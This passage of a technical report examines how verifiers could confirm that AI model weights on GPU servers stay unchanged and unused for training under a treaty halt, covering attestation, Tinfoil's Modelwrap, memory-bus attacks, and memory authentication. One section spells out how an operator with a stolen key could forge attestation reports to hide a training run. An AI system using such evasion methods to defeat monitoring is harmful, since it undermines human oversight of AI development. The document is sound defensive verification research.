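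The reviewers therefore have to read the program carefully. If it reads the file once to hash it and again to copy it to the GPUs, the operator, who controls the disk, could supply the approved weights the first time and different ones the second. The program must hash the same bytes that it copies, or check each block whenever it reads that block from the disk, as the company Tinfoil does with its Modelwrap system.

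Checking that the program never writes to the weights is harder. HBM is ordinary writable memory, and serving constantly writes to other parts of it, so a single wrong address could overwrite some of the weights. Some serving programs also include functions that replace weights without a restart, for use in reinforcement learning. An approved version would have to leave these out, along with remote logins and any way to load new code.

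Attestation would not reveal that someone had exploited a bug after launch. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes an attestation as evidence of a particular launch state. A new nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements behind it may date from when the machine started. Old measurements are less of a problem for GPU firmware, because hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset, but no such lock protects the weights. The program could hash the weights again at random moments, which would catch some accidental or malicious changes, but an attacker who controlled the program could make it return the expected hash.

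Although this approach depends on software, it has advantages over firmware snapshots. The verifier has approved the program that answers requests, so it knows which weights the program uses, and it also knows what else can run. NVIDIA assigns each GPU to a single VM, so if the verifier has approved everything in that VM, a training job cannot use the spare 428 GB.

The approach could also cover the time between checks. At launch, the program could create a signing key that exists only in the VM's protected memory, and keep using it to answer the verifier. To train on the GPUs, the operator would have to remove them from the VM and reset them, which would destroy the keys the GPUs share with the VM. The approved program would detect this and stop signing. The processor would also need settings that forbid copying a running VM. The verifier would see any swap only as an interruption, which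 the operator would have to explain.

Agreeing on the program may be the main practical difficulty. AI companies treat their serving methods as trade secrets and update them often. Gloria Z notes that the software must be open to audit without revealing proprietary techniques, a problem that companies selling private AI services also face.

### A design for secrecy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) shows how an AI company might combine these pieces to keep users' data private and prevent the cloud provider from seeing the model. The weights reach the provider encrypted. A key service releases the decryption key only to an enclave whose attestation matches an approved program, and the enclave then decrypts and loads the weights.

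Much of this would help check that weights stay the same. The verifier would also want an audited program, hardware evidence that the program is running unaltered, and an enclave with debugging turned off. The verifier could adapt the rule for releasing the key into a rule for accepting a server as compliant.

The encryption itself would do little for a verifier, because a company that has already trained a model has an unencrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that the owner of a dangerous model might want to isolate the weights from everyone, including itself, from the start of training. If an owner had done this, the key service could control where the model ran, but this would only help with models trained that way before the halt.

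The design also assumes that the model's owner decides which programs to approve. That would not work under a halt, because an enclave can hide a training run as well as it hides inference, and the white paper says confidential computing also suits training and fine-tuning. The verifier would therefore have to approve the programs instead. It would also have to deal with the links between accelerators, which the white paper leaves out of scope.

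The white paper describes attaching accelerators without their own security features to an enclave on the host processor. This might extend the approach beyond NVIDIA, but the verifier would have no signed report from the accelerator itself.

### From one server to a verifiable data centre

In the May 2025 talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposed extending attestation to an entire data centre. Processors, GPUs and network chips would sign reports on their state. Tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls would show whether anyone had interfered with the equipment, and outside auditors could check the evidence. Aarne suggested that a state could use such a system to prove that it was running a particular model with particular safeguards, without revealing the weights.

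Applying this to a halt would require an inventory of GPUs, listed by their identity certificates. At any time, the verifier would expect every GPU either to be running an approved program or to be switched off. The verifier would need the cameras, or measurements of power use, to check any GPUs that don't return a report, because reports from other GPUs provide no information about them.

The strongest reason to build on this feature is that companies already have commercial incentives to improve it. Gloria Z points out that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil all run services based on confidential VMs, and that an auditor would do much the same checks as a user's app does when connecting to such a service. Coverage is also spreading beyond GPUs. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar reports for network cards and the switches that connect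 GPUs.

Still, the system is difficult to operate at this scale. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA listed attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system among the challenges of moving to whole racks. VentureBeat reported a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents had problems validating attestations. Aarne argues that the technology needs precise standards before an agreement can require it.

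Another reason a rival state may reject the idea is that NVIDIA controls too much of it. NVIDIA issues the device certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and says which certificates to reject. It could certify a key that belonged to no real GPU and use it to sign any report it liked. China would also have to trust Intel or AMD, which are American too. The United States, by contrast, could worry mainly about the owner tampering with the hardware when checking a Chinese data centre full of H200s.

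Beijing could save its own copy of the reference values, so that NVIDIA could not change them unnoticed. But a matching hash identifies the firmware without showing what it does. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for using enclaves in AI governance. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA names one processor inside the GPU as the source of the attestation report in its patents and another in a company presentation, and they could not establish which was correct.

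## A deployed weight check, Tinfoil's Modelwrap

Because NVIDIA's hardware doesn't measure weights, the program that loads them has to do it. Tinfoil, a company that sells access to AI models running in enclaves, uses such a system, called Modelwrap, in its commercial service. Tinfoil (2026) introduced it in February, in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, as a way for customers to verify which weights they are being served. Almost everything known about Modelwrap comes from Tinfoil, although the code is public. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lists Tinfoil among several companies that offer confidential inference in production.

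### What customers can't tell from the answers

A company that sells access to a large model could save money by secretly serving a smaller model or a quantized copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether customers could detect this from the text they receive. They trained classifiers on thousands of answers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit quantized version. The classifiers were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

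A statistical test that compared whole sets of answers worked better on larger models, but it was no better than chance if the provider used the quantized model for only 20% of requests. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model. In experiments on GPT-2, a small, older model, *Trust from afar* found that detection depended more on the choice of questions than on how someone had changed the model.

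Cai and colleagues suggest enclaves as a possible solution, since the customer could then rely on evidence from the hardware.

### From 140 GB to 32 bytes

An enclave loads the weights from disk after it has started, by which time the processor has already measured the software. Modelwrap therefore puts a fingerprint of the weights into the configuration that the processor measures. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* gives the details of the later steps:

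1. Modelwrap downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image, always in the same layout.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image. For 140 GB of weights, the root is 32 bytes long.
4. Tinfoil puts the root in a configuration file that also specifies the serving software and its settings, and publishes the file.
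5. When the confidential VM starts, its kernel (the core of the operating system) receives a line of settings containing the hash of the configuration file. The processor's signed attestation report covers this line.
6. The VM checks the configuration file against that hash, reads the root from it, and opens the disk image through dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block it reads from the disk.

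Anyone can repeat the first three steps for a public model and should get the same root. Tinfoil reports that packing Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds.

The owner of a private model can pack it without publishing the weights, and customers can still confirm that they are getting the same model each time. This would suit a state that was willing to register its models but not to reveal them.

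### Checking one block by hand

Modelwrap uses 4 KB blocks, or 4,096 bytes each. With 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, one block has room for 128 of them. As the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page explains, the tree groups hashes into blocks of this kind, then hashes those blocks, and so on up to a single block. For 140 GB, the numbers are:

| Contents | Number of 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
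| First level of hashes | 267,029 |
| Second level | 2,087 |
| Third level | 17 |
| Top level | 1 |

Suppose the serving program asks for weight block number 5,000,000, with all numbering starting at zero. dm-verity does the following:

1. It hashes the weight block and compares the result with entry 64 in block 39,062 of the first level.
2. That block of hashes also came from the operator's disk, so dm-verity hashes it and compares the result with entry 22 in block 305 of the second level.
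3. It hashes that block and compares the result with entry 49 in block 2 of the third level.
4. It hashes that block and compares the result with entry 2 in the top block.
5. It hashes the top block and compares the result with the 32-byte root.

The check takes five hashes, whereas a tree that joined hashes in pairs would need about 27. If any comparison fails, the program receives an error instead of the data.

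Checking most blocks takes fewer hashes, because the kernel can keep hash blocks in memory after checking them. Reading all 140 GB in order takes about 34.4 million hashes, only slightly more than one per weight block. The tree takes up 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights, which matches the storage overhead Tinfoil measured. The example server's 700 GB of weights would also need four levels of hashes, so checking one block would again take five hashes.

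The main drawback is a slower start. In Tinfoil's tests, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks. If the example server normally took two minutes to read its weights, it would take a little over three and a half. Once the weights are loaded, the checks don't slow down serving.

### Why a check at boot can bind later reads

In Tinfoil's system, the processor signs a measurement that covers both the root hash and the kernel that enforces it. This addresses an objection from a commenter in the Hacker News thread *How an inference provider can prove they're not serving a quantized model*, who said a provider could give customers the right hash and run something else. The objection would hold if the provider only published the hash.

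If Tinfoil started the VM with a different root, or with a kernel that skipped the checks, the measurement would change and the customer's software would refuse to connect. If Tinfoil started the approved VM and then altered the disk, dm-verity would reject the altered blocks. The customer therefore knows which weights the VM can read from that disk before the VM reads any of them.

dm-verity checks the data as it arrives in the VM's protected memory, so the operator also can't swap the file between a check and the load.

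Some dm-verity settings would undermine this. One logs a corrupted block but still passes it to the program. Another checks each block only the first time the program reads it, so it would miss later changes to the disk. A verifier would need to confirm that the approved software uses neither. The published code, Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), at least hardcodes the hash function and block sizes and ignores the unverified settings stored on the disk.

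### Where the guarantee ends

dm-verity has no further role once the serving program has copied the weights into GPU memory. From then on, keeping them unchanged depends on the attested software and the enclave, or on additional protection in the memory itself.

vLLM, the open-source serving program that Tinfoil uses, can quantize weights as it loads them, which would change the weights but not the root. The settings that control this are in the attested configuration, so a careful customer should read the whole configuration as well as compare the root.

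A read-only disk doesn't prevent training either. Tinfoil also rents out enclaves in which customers run their own software, and these customers can attach writable encrypted disks whose contents the attestation doesn't measure. If an operator persuaded a verifier to approve a program with a hidden training function, the program could read the original 700 GB of weights through dm-verity, train a copy in GPU memory and save the result to a writable disk. Every block would pass the check, because training only needs to read the original weights. A treaty verifier would therefore have to review the program, forbid writable disks and limit what the program can send over the network.

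Tinfoil can also change which weights it serves. Customers' requests pass through a router that runs in another enclave and has a fixed list linking each model name to a public code repository. The router accepts the latest release in the model's repository. If Tinfoil publishes a release with new weights, the change appears in a public log, but customers don't have to approve it first. Under a halt, the verifier would want to approve each new root before any server could use it.

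### Outside review

Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* explains how customers can inspect the code and rebuild the software. It mentions a SOC 2 Type II examination, which assesses a company's security controls, but does not mention an independent audit of Modelwrap.

Reviews of similar systems suggest that such an audit would be worthwhile. Ten consultants from NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute (NCC Group, 2025). Even that review excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform that one part of the service runs on.

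The most relevant audit covers WhatsApp's private AI service, which also combines AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the processor had measured the software. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load malicious code without affecting the attestation.

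A flaw like this would defeat Modelwrap too. The root and every disk block would still match, even as the malicious code changed the weights in memory. Meta fixed the serious problems before launch, and there is no evidence that Tinfoil's system has the same ones. But Trail of Bits expects other enclave systems to repeat such mistakes.

Tinfoil's platform has at least had one demanding outside user. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post on Tinfoil's blog, describes how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used the platform to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200s. That hardware is almost exactly the example server. Confidential computing slowed ordinary serving by 6.7%. It slowed serving by 33% when tools for examining the model's internal workings were attached, mostly because the tools required more communication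 between the processor and the GPUs.

The aim was to let an outside auditor test a company's model without the auditor seeing the weights or the company seeing the tests. A treaty verifier would need a similar arrangement, but would have to worry much more about an owner willing to attack the hardware.

### The customer's question and the treaty's

A customer wants to know whether the model they paid for answered their request. A treaty verifier wants to know whether the hardware was doing anything else. Modelwrap, together with the attested software around it, helps much more with the first question:

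| Claim | For a customer | For a treaty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Supported when the weights load | Supported when the weights load, on servers that provide a report |
| Constancy | Every restart loads the same bytes; between restarts, it depends on the software | The same |
| Use | Supported for the customer's own requests | Not shown for other people's requests without reviewing the whole service |
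| Completeness | Not needed | Limited to what the approved VM can run |

A customer can check that the attested weights are used for their requests because their connection is encrypted with a key that exists only inside the enclave and appears in the attestation report. The treaty verifier has no such connection for other people's requests. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that hashes the weights once at startup and then signs that hash along with its inputs and outputs. Adding this could let a regulator check the signed records later, but the records would not cover work that the operator chose not to record.

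The larger gap is completeness, because customers check only the servers they use. An operator could serve customers honestly from ten servers while training a new model on an eleventh, and the customers' checks would all pass. To find the eleventh, a treaty verifier would still need the inventory of GPUs that attesting a whole data centre requires.

Most AI services would also have to adopt something like Modelwrap first. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined (Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI) offered attested inference through its model API, although cloud companies already had much of the underlying technology. In its assessment, vendors could adapt that technology if a regulator required them to within two to three years.

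### If the operator might attack the hardware

Tinfoil says in its FAQ that the service does not protect against physical attacks, and it acknowledges that researchers with physical access have extracted keys from AMD's enclaves and forged attestations from Intel's. A forged report could contain the approved root even if the server never ran dm-verity.

An operator could take a key from one processor in a laboratory and use it to sign reports for any server. A verifier could make this harder by accepting reports only from registered processors. Trail of Bits notes that Meta had to add controls on which processors its service trusts, and that Meta now publishes the identities of authorised machines in an external log. Under a treaty, inspectors would also have to confirm that the registered processors were in the declared building, and seal the servers so that opening one would leave visible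 evidence.

A list and seals would not be enough if the operator had extracted a key before the inspectors arrived. The verifier would also want evidence that doesn't depend on secrets in the operator's chips, such as measurements of the server's power use or network traffic.

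## Physical attacks on attestation by a state that owns the hardware

Stealing a signing key from a server processor has become cheap. In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing $1,000 or less. All three require someone to open the server and attach a device to its memory. Guards and locked doors make this difficult in a commercial data centre, but under a halt the guards would work for the state suspected of violating it.

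### What chipmakers leave out of scope

In an ordinary cloud service, customers trust the provider to protect the hardware, and courts can enforce the contracts between the companies involved (Rezabek et al., 2026). Two rival governments have no court that can enforce an agreement between them.

Chipmakers designed their enclaves for the commercial arrangement. Intel places WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its memory encryption, which offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel maintained that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". NVIDIA has published no full specification of its GPUs' confidential mode, but according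 to Gu and colleagues, it regards probing the memory inside a GPU's package as too impractical to defend against.

These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud customer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, calls a hardware attack inside a big provider's data centre "loud". An attacker would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would know about it. A state attacking its own server has none of these problems. It can also buy an identical server, practise in a laboratory for as long as it likes, and use only the attacks that work reliably.

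### Three attacks on server memory

A processor keeps most of an enclave's data in separate memory modules and encrypts the data before sending it there. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket, where it can observe or redirect the traffic.

On Intel servers, encryption doesn't fully hide that traffic from an observer. When Intel moved enclaves from PCs to servers, it chose a simpler kind of encryption so that it could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. With this encryption, the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without breaking the cipher, and a program using a secret key may produce enough repetition to reveal the key.

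The equipment is inexpensive. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the first two attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the third attack's interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron (*TEE.fail*, 2026). An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
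|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Intel | Intel and AMD | Intel and AMD |
| Memory | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 (older) | DDR5 (current) |
| Access | Memory modules and the host's operating system | Memory modules and the host's operating system | Memory modules and the host's operating system |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What failed | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys | Secrecy and integrity of enclave memory | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys and, on AMD, of keys inside a confidential VM |
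| Vendor's response | Out of scope | Intel: out of scope, though newer processors have a partial defence | Out of scope |

Battering RAM lets an attacker write to protected memory as well as read it. The attacker could use this to change an approved program after the processor has measured it. The attack leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven (2025), where some of its inventors work. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer processors as additional protection against this type of attack.

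TEE.fail matters most for current servers because it works on Intel's TDX, the technology that protects whole VMs. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked. The Ritual employee wrote that this takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report full of nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust rating. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption with an update, so these processors will remain vulnerable.

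On AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside the VM, not the processor's attestation key. This would still be a serious problem if a verifier relied on an approved program to create a key at launch and keep signing with it, because an operator who copied the key could move the GPUs elsewhere, train on them, and keep answering the verifier.

### Whether the GPU's attestation broke

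Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes TEE.fail as defeating the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, but the attack defeats NVIDIA's only indirectly. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, presented it as their own, and then ran the work without any enclave protection. They did not extract a key from a GPU or forge a GPU's report.

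This worked because a verifier depends on the host processor's report to show that a GPU's report came from the same server, and the processor's report can't show that once an attacker can forge it.

The interposers fit ordinary memory modules, so they could not reach HBM, which is inside the GPU's package. If GPU firmware took snapshots of the weights and signed them with the GPU's own key, as Shavit proposed, stealing the host's key would not be enough to forge a snapshot. A state laboratory might still extract the GPU's key, since it could afford to destroy many GPUs while trying.

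### From a stolen key to a false claim about weights

Suppose the verifier has approved the example server's software and registered the Merkle root of its 700 GB of weights. The operator has copied the host processor's attestation key. A false claim could then go as follows:

1. The operator starts ordinary software on the server, with no enclave, and trains a new model on the eight GPUs.
2. The verifier sends a fresh nonce and asks for a report.
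3. The operator's software writes a report containing the approved measurements, the registered root and the nonce, and signs it with the stolen key.
4. It adds genuine GPU reports. These could come from idle GPUs elsewhere or perhaps from the GPUs doing the training, because the reports don't cover a GPU's work.
5. The verifier checks every signature and hash, and they all match.

Although the hash function and the Merkle tree have worked correctly, the attestation no longer proves presence, constancy, use or completeness, because the evidence for all four depended on the same signature.

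Ten such servers would take about 146 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit. The operator would need to steal only one key if the verifier accepted any genuine Intel key, or ten if the verifier tied each key to a particular server. Stealing ten would take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each.

Some blockchain networks were already relying on attestation without controlling who owned the servers. The Ritual employee's post reviews their responses to the attacks. Every network that published a response either already had other controls over who could join or added them afterwards.

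### Side channels and attacks through software

A side channel is an indirect clue to what a program is doing, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of a shared cache it uses. Side channels mainly threaten secrecy. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from Intel's confidential VMs. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (April 2026) that careful programming inside the VM can prevent the leak.

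Side channels endanger a weight check when they reveal a signing key. An operator who only uses one to read users' prompts has not changed any weights. Performance counters, which NVIDIA turns off in its full confidential mode, can also leak secrets. Gloria Z gives the example of CounterSEVeillance, an attack that uses them to learn what a protected program is computing.

Guards would not notice an attack that needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Someone who has this secret can sign reports as though the chip were running fully updated firmware. Installing new firmware would not replace the secret, because it is stored in fuses inside the chip. A cautious verifier would therefore have to stop accepting reports from any Milan processor that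 the owner had controlled without supervision.

### Chips altered before they arrive

The attacks described so far assume genuine chips. A state could also alter a chip's design or manufacture so that it misreports the weights from the start. The prover has an equally serious concern, which is that a monitoring chip supplied by the verifier could be used to spy on its models.

Inspection may not find the alteration. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites research in which attackers changed only the dopants, the impurities that give each part of a chip its electrical properties, without adding circuits or altering the layout. The change was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

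The closest precedent is nuclear arms control. An inspector needs to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works, so both sides need to trust the electronics that make the measurement. Researchers have worked on this for three decades and, in Cankaya's assessment, have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". A GPU has tens of billions of transistors, which makes it far more complex than those chips.

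A hidden flaw also limits what repeated checks can achieve. If there is a probability $b$ that the chip taking random snapshots is secretly compromised, the chance that $k$ snapshots catch weights swapped out for a fraction $p$ of the time falls from $1-(1-p)^k$ to

$$(1-b)\left(1-(1-p)^k\right).$$

With $p$ = 5% and 60 snapshots, the chance of detection is 95% for a chip that hasn't been compromised. If $b$ is 20%, the chance falls to 76%, and more snapshots can't raise it above 80%. The verifier would do better to add a different kind of evidence that doesn't depend on the same chip.

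### What the defences cost

**Guarded sites.** Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. He also expects an agreement to be politically and commercially acceptable only if verification costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Suppose a server costs $300,000 and a guard costs $100,000 a year. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five guards, or $500,000 a year. That is a small expense for a thousand servers worth $300 million. But two servers are enough to require monitoring under the draft treaty, and guarding them would cost nearly as much each year as buying them did. It would therefore make sense to move small clusters into a few guarded buildings.

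Guards can't undo a theft that happened before they arrived. The Ritual employee's post describes a reset that gives an Intel processor a new identity, so that endorsements of the old one no longer apply. Inspectors could watch each reset, register the new identity and guard the processor from then on. Intel has also specified how an owner can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, although the tools had not been released when the post was written. Under a treaty, the inspectors would have to sign instead of the owner.

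A tamper-detecting enclosure like the one proposed for FlexHEG would make extraction harder, but it would also slow repairs, and false alarms would put working servers out of use. Cankaya regards such sensors as a helpful additional layer but doubts that unguarded ones will soon be able to withstand a highly capable state.

**Laboratory inspection.** Inspectors could remove random chips and take them apart. If a fraction $f$ of the chips are altered and the laboratory recognises an altered chip with probability $d$, inspecting $n$ chips finds at least one with probability of about

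$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

If 80 of a data centre's 8,000 GPUs (1%) had been altered, a laboratory that recognised every altered chip would need to examine about 300 GPUs for a 95% chance of finding one. If the inspection destroyed them, the data centre would lose nearly 4% of its GPUs. If the laboratory recognised only one altered chip in ten, it would need to examine about 3,000. No sample would be large enough to find an alteration that the laboratory cannot detect. Taking chips apart also wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a key from a genuine chip if the copying left no trace.

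Each side could supply its own processor, give both the same data, and accept a result only if they agree. Neither side then has to trust the other's chip. For example, an American and a Chinese processor could both hash a block of weights, and a false hash from one would not match the correct hash from the other.

This approach has two main drawbacks. Someone has to investigate every disagreement, which might come from cheating or an ordinary fault. A compromised processor could also be made to produce faults that leak information one bit at a time, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

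A more basic problem is that both processors depend on the GPU to send them the real weights. If the GPU reads its own memory and sends them a clean copy instead of the weights in use, the processors will agree on the expected hash. A second processor can remove the need to trust a single chip to compute the hash, but the verifier must still trust the GPU to supply the right data. This is one reason to collect evidence outside the GPU, for instance by tapping its network connections.

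### The dispute over mutually trusted chips

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers also wrote the draft treaty. He recommends that people working on verification "strongly" lower the priority of making AI chips or general-purpose processors that rival states could both trust. In his alternative, each side relies on its own simple chips, and both sides need to inspect only physical parts such as optical fibre splitters, in which a microscope can show where the glass joins. He wants equipment that can be ready in weeks or months.

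In an essay written during a MIRI fellowship, Gloria Z is more hopeful about enclaves. She accepts that today's enclaves are "unacceptably vulnerable" for a treaty, and that a state could extract keys through the memory bus relatively easily. But she sees most of the weaknesses as ordinary engineering problems that years of testing could reduce. She cites security chips with open designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, as evidence that hardware can become easier to audit. She also expects companies that sell private AI services to pay for much of this work.

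The commercial argument is limited because, as Gloria Z concedes, a company gains little from defending its product against extreme adversaries. The vendors' refusal to fix the memory-bus attacks is consistent with that assessment. The essay also does not settle who creates and certifies the keys. One possible solution is a key that the chip regenerates from tiny variations in its own silicon, so there is no stored key to steal. The Ritual employee's post describes a four-year programme to build such a signing device.

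Cankaya's alternative would still require each side to have chips that it trusts, and he admits that protecting even these against every software attack isn't easy. His paper is a working draft, published partly to get criticism from experts.

The nuclear experience is a strong argument against trying to prove that a whole GPU is trustworthy, but a weaker one against using a small, open chip that only computes and signs hashes, which is closer to the minimal devices that arms control researchers managed to build. Such a chip would be worth including as one of several layers, since a cheating state would have to defeat all of them at the same time.

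A halt that began soon would have to rely on processors already installed. The verifier could treat an attestation report from one of these processors as strong evidence only if its own inspectors could account for where the processor had been and who had touched it.

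## Accelerator memory that locks, authenticates or logs writes to weights

Even if inspectors have guarded every processor since it left the factory and its attestation reports are genuine, the weights in a GPU's memory are still ordinary data that any program with write access can change. Modelwrap, for example, checks weights as they enter the server, then relies on the approved software not to change them. Researchers have designed stronger protections for the period after loading, but the H200 can only mark the weights as read-only, which is the weakest protection.

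### Read-only pages

A GPU's page tables record where each page of memory is and whether programs may write to it. Serving software could load the 700 GB of weights, mark their pages read-only, and leave the KV cache writable. If a bug then directed a write at the weights, the program would get an error and the weights would not change.

Marking the weights' memory pages read-only protects them only from parties that cannot edit the page tables. On a GPU in ordinary use, a driver on the host computer manages the tables, and the owner controls that computer. The owner could make the pages writable, train for an hour, and make them read-only again, and the tables would contain no record of the change.

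In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver runs inside the confidential VM, so the approved software controls the page tables. The verifier could require a driver and serving program that make the weights read-only and have no function for making them writable again. But the evidence that the server was running this software would come from the host processor's attestation, which the TEE.fail attack showed how to forge.

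### Locking out the host

On Huawei's Ascend accelerators, too, the host computer normally sets up the memory mapping and has full access to the model. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, describe a way to take that access away without relying on an enclave in the host processor. It works as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that carry out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The host copies them to the accelerator.
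2. When the host asks the accelerator to run the model, the accelerator's firmware removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, its input and its working data. If this fails, the firmware stops.
3. The firmware checks that the queued operations are the ones the model's owner approved, in the right order.
4. The firmware decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the output and lets the host read only the memory that holds it.

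The weights stay locked until the host unloads the model or something interrupts the run. At Huawei, Dhar and colleagues built a prototype by modifying the firmware of a real Ascend 910A, so the design needs no new hardware. The prototype generally slowed Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights by less than 0.1%. Loading takes longer because the firmware needs 2.47 microseconds to remove the host's access to each 4 KB page. At that rate, locking an 87.5 GB shard would take about 53 seconds.

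The lock keeps the host out, but programs on the accelerator can still write to the weights. Dhar and colleagues intended this so that customers could train models as well as run them. Step 3 may be more useful for a treaty than the lock. If the verifier approved the list of operations, and none of them computed gradients or updated weights, the accelerator would reject an ordinary training job. The paper does not propose this use, and someone would have to check that the approved operations could not be combined to train a model indirectly.

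The verifier would also have to trust the firmware, which Huawei signs.

### Tags that detect a changed block

Memory authentication protects weights even when an attacker can write directly to the memory. The chip keeps a secret key and stores a short tag with each block of data. When it reads the block again, it recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the two differ. The tag is

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}_K(D, A, v),$$

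where $D$ is the block's data, usually encrypted, $A$ is its address and $v$ is its version number. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function like a hash that nobody can compute without the key $K$.

The tag has to cover the data, the address and the version number. If it covered only the data, an attacker could move a valid block to another address. If it covered the data and the address but not the version number, an attacker could save a block and its tag, wait for the chip to write something newer there, and then put the old pair back. When the tag also covers the version number, a chip that has moved from version 2 to version 3 will check the old block against version 3, and the tag won't match.

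The chip therefore has to track the current version of every block, which adds a lot of overhead on an ordinary processor because its programs write to memory in unpredictable ways. Intel's SGX enclaves, for example, stored a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, adding 11% to the storage. At that rate, version numbers for the example server's weights would take up 77 GB. An attacker could also tamper with the stored version numbers, so the processor has to protect them with a tree of hashes whose root stays on the chip.

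*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), also written MGX, describes a design that avoids nearly all of this overhead for AI accelerators. A neural network uses memory in a regular pattern, so the chip can work out most version numbers when it needs them.

Two counters on the chip are enough to produce the version numbers. One goes up with every new input. The results of layer 12 for input number 500 get a version number made from 500 and 12, and the chip can reconstruct that number when the next layer reads the results. The other counter, $CTR_W$, provides the version number for all the weights. It stays the same throughout inference and goes up by one when the accelerator loads a new model or a training step updates the weights.

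MGX needs no stored version numbers and no tree. It also uses fewer tags, because each one can cover about a kilobyte of data. With an 8-byte tag per kilobyte, the tags for the example server's weights would take up about 5.5 GB. In the tests, conventional protection slowed inference by 15% and training by 24%, while MGX slowed both by less than 1%.

Hua and colleagues obtained these results in simulation, combining a circuit-level model of a small accelerator with a memory simulator. They ran four image-recognition networks, and the example model has more than 10,000 times as many weights as any of them. They could not find an open-source training accelerator, so they estimated training from inference and left out the weight update, the step that matters most under a halt. The networks also had no KV cache, which persists from one token to the next and would need its own version numbers.

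### From a version number to a write log

Hua and colleagues use the counter $CTR_W$ inside the chip to detect tampering with memory. Their design lets a remote user verify a hash of the weights, but they don't propose signing the counter or showing it to anyone. Using the counter as evidence in a treaty would extend their design.

Suppose the chip signed a statement that included the registered Merkle root, the value of the counter $CTR_W$ and a nonce from the verifier. If every authorised write to the weights raises the counter, and it is 3 at both noon and one o'clock, then no authorised write occurred during that hour.

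Two matching hashes can't show that the weights stayed loaded between them. An operator could remove the weights at 12:05, train something else in their place and restore them before one o'clock, and the hashes would still match. But restoring the weights counts as a load, so the counter would have gone up to at least 4. The counter would record every such swap, while random firmware snapshots might miss one.

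The counter would also reveal small changes that block sampling would usually miss. All the weights share one version number, so if the operator retrained a single 1 MB block, the chip would have to write new tags for the whole 87.5 GB shard.

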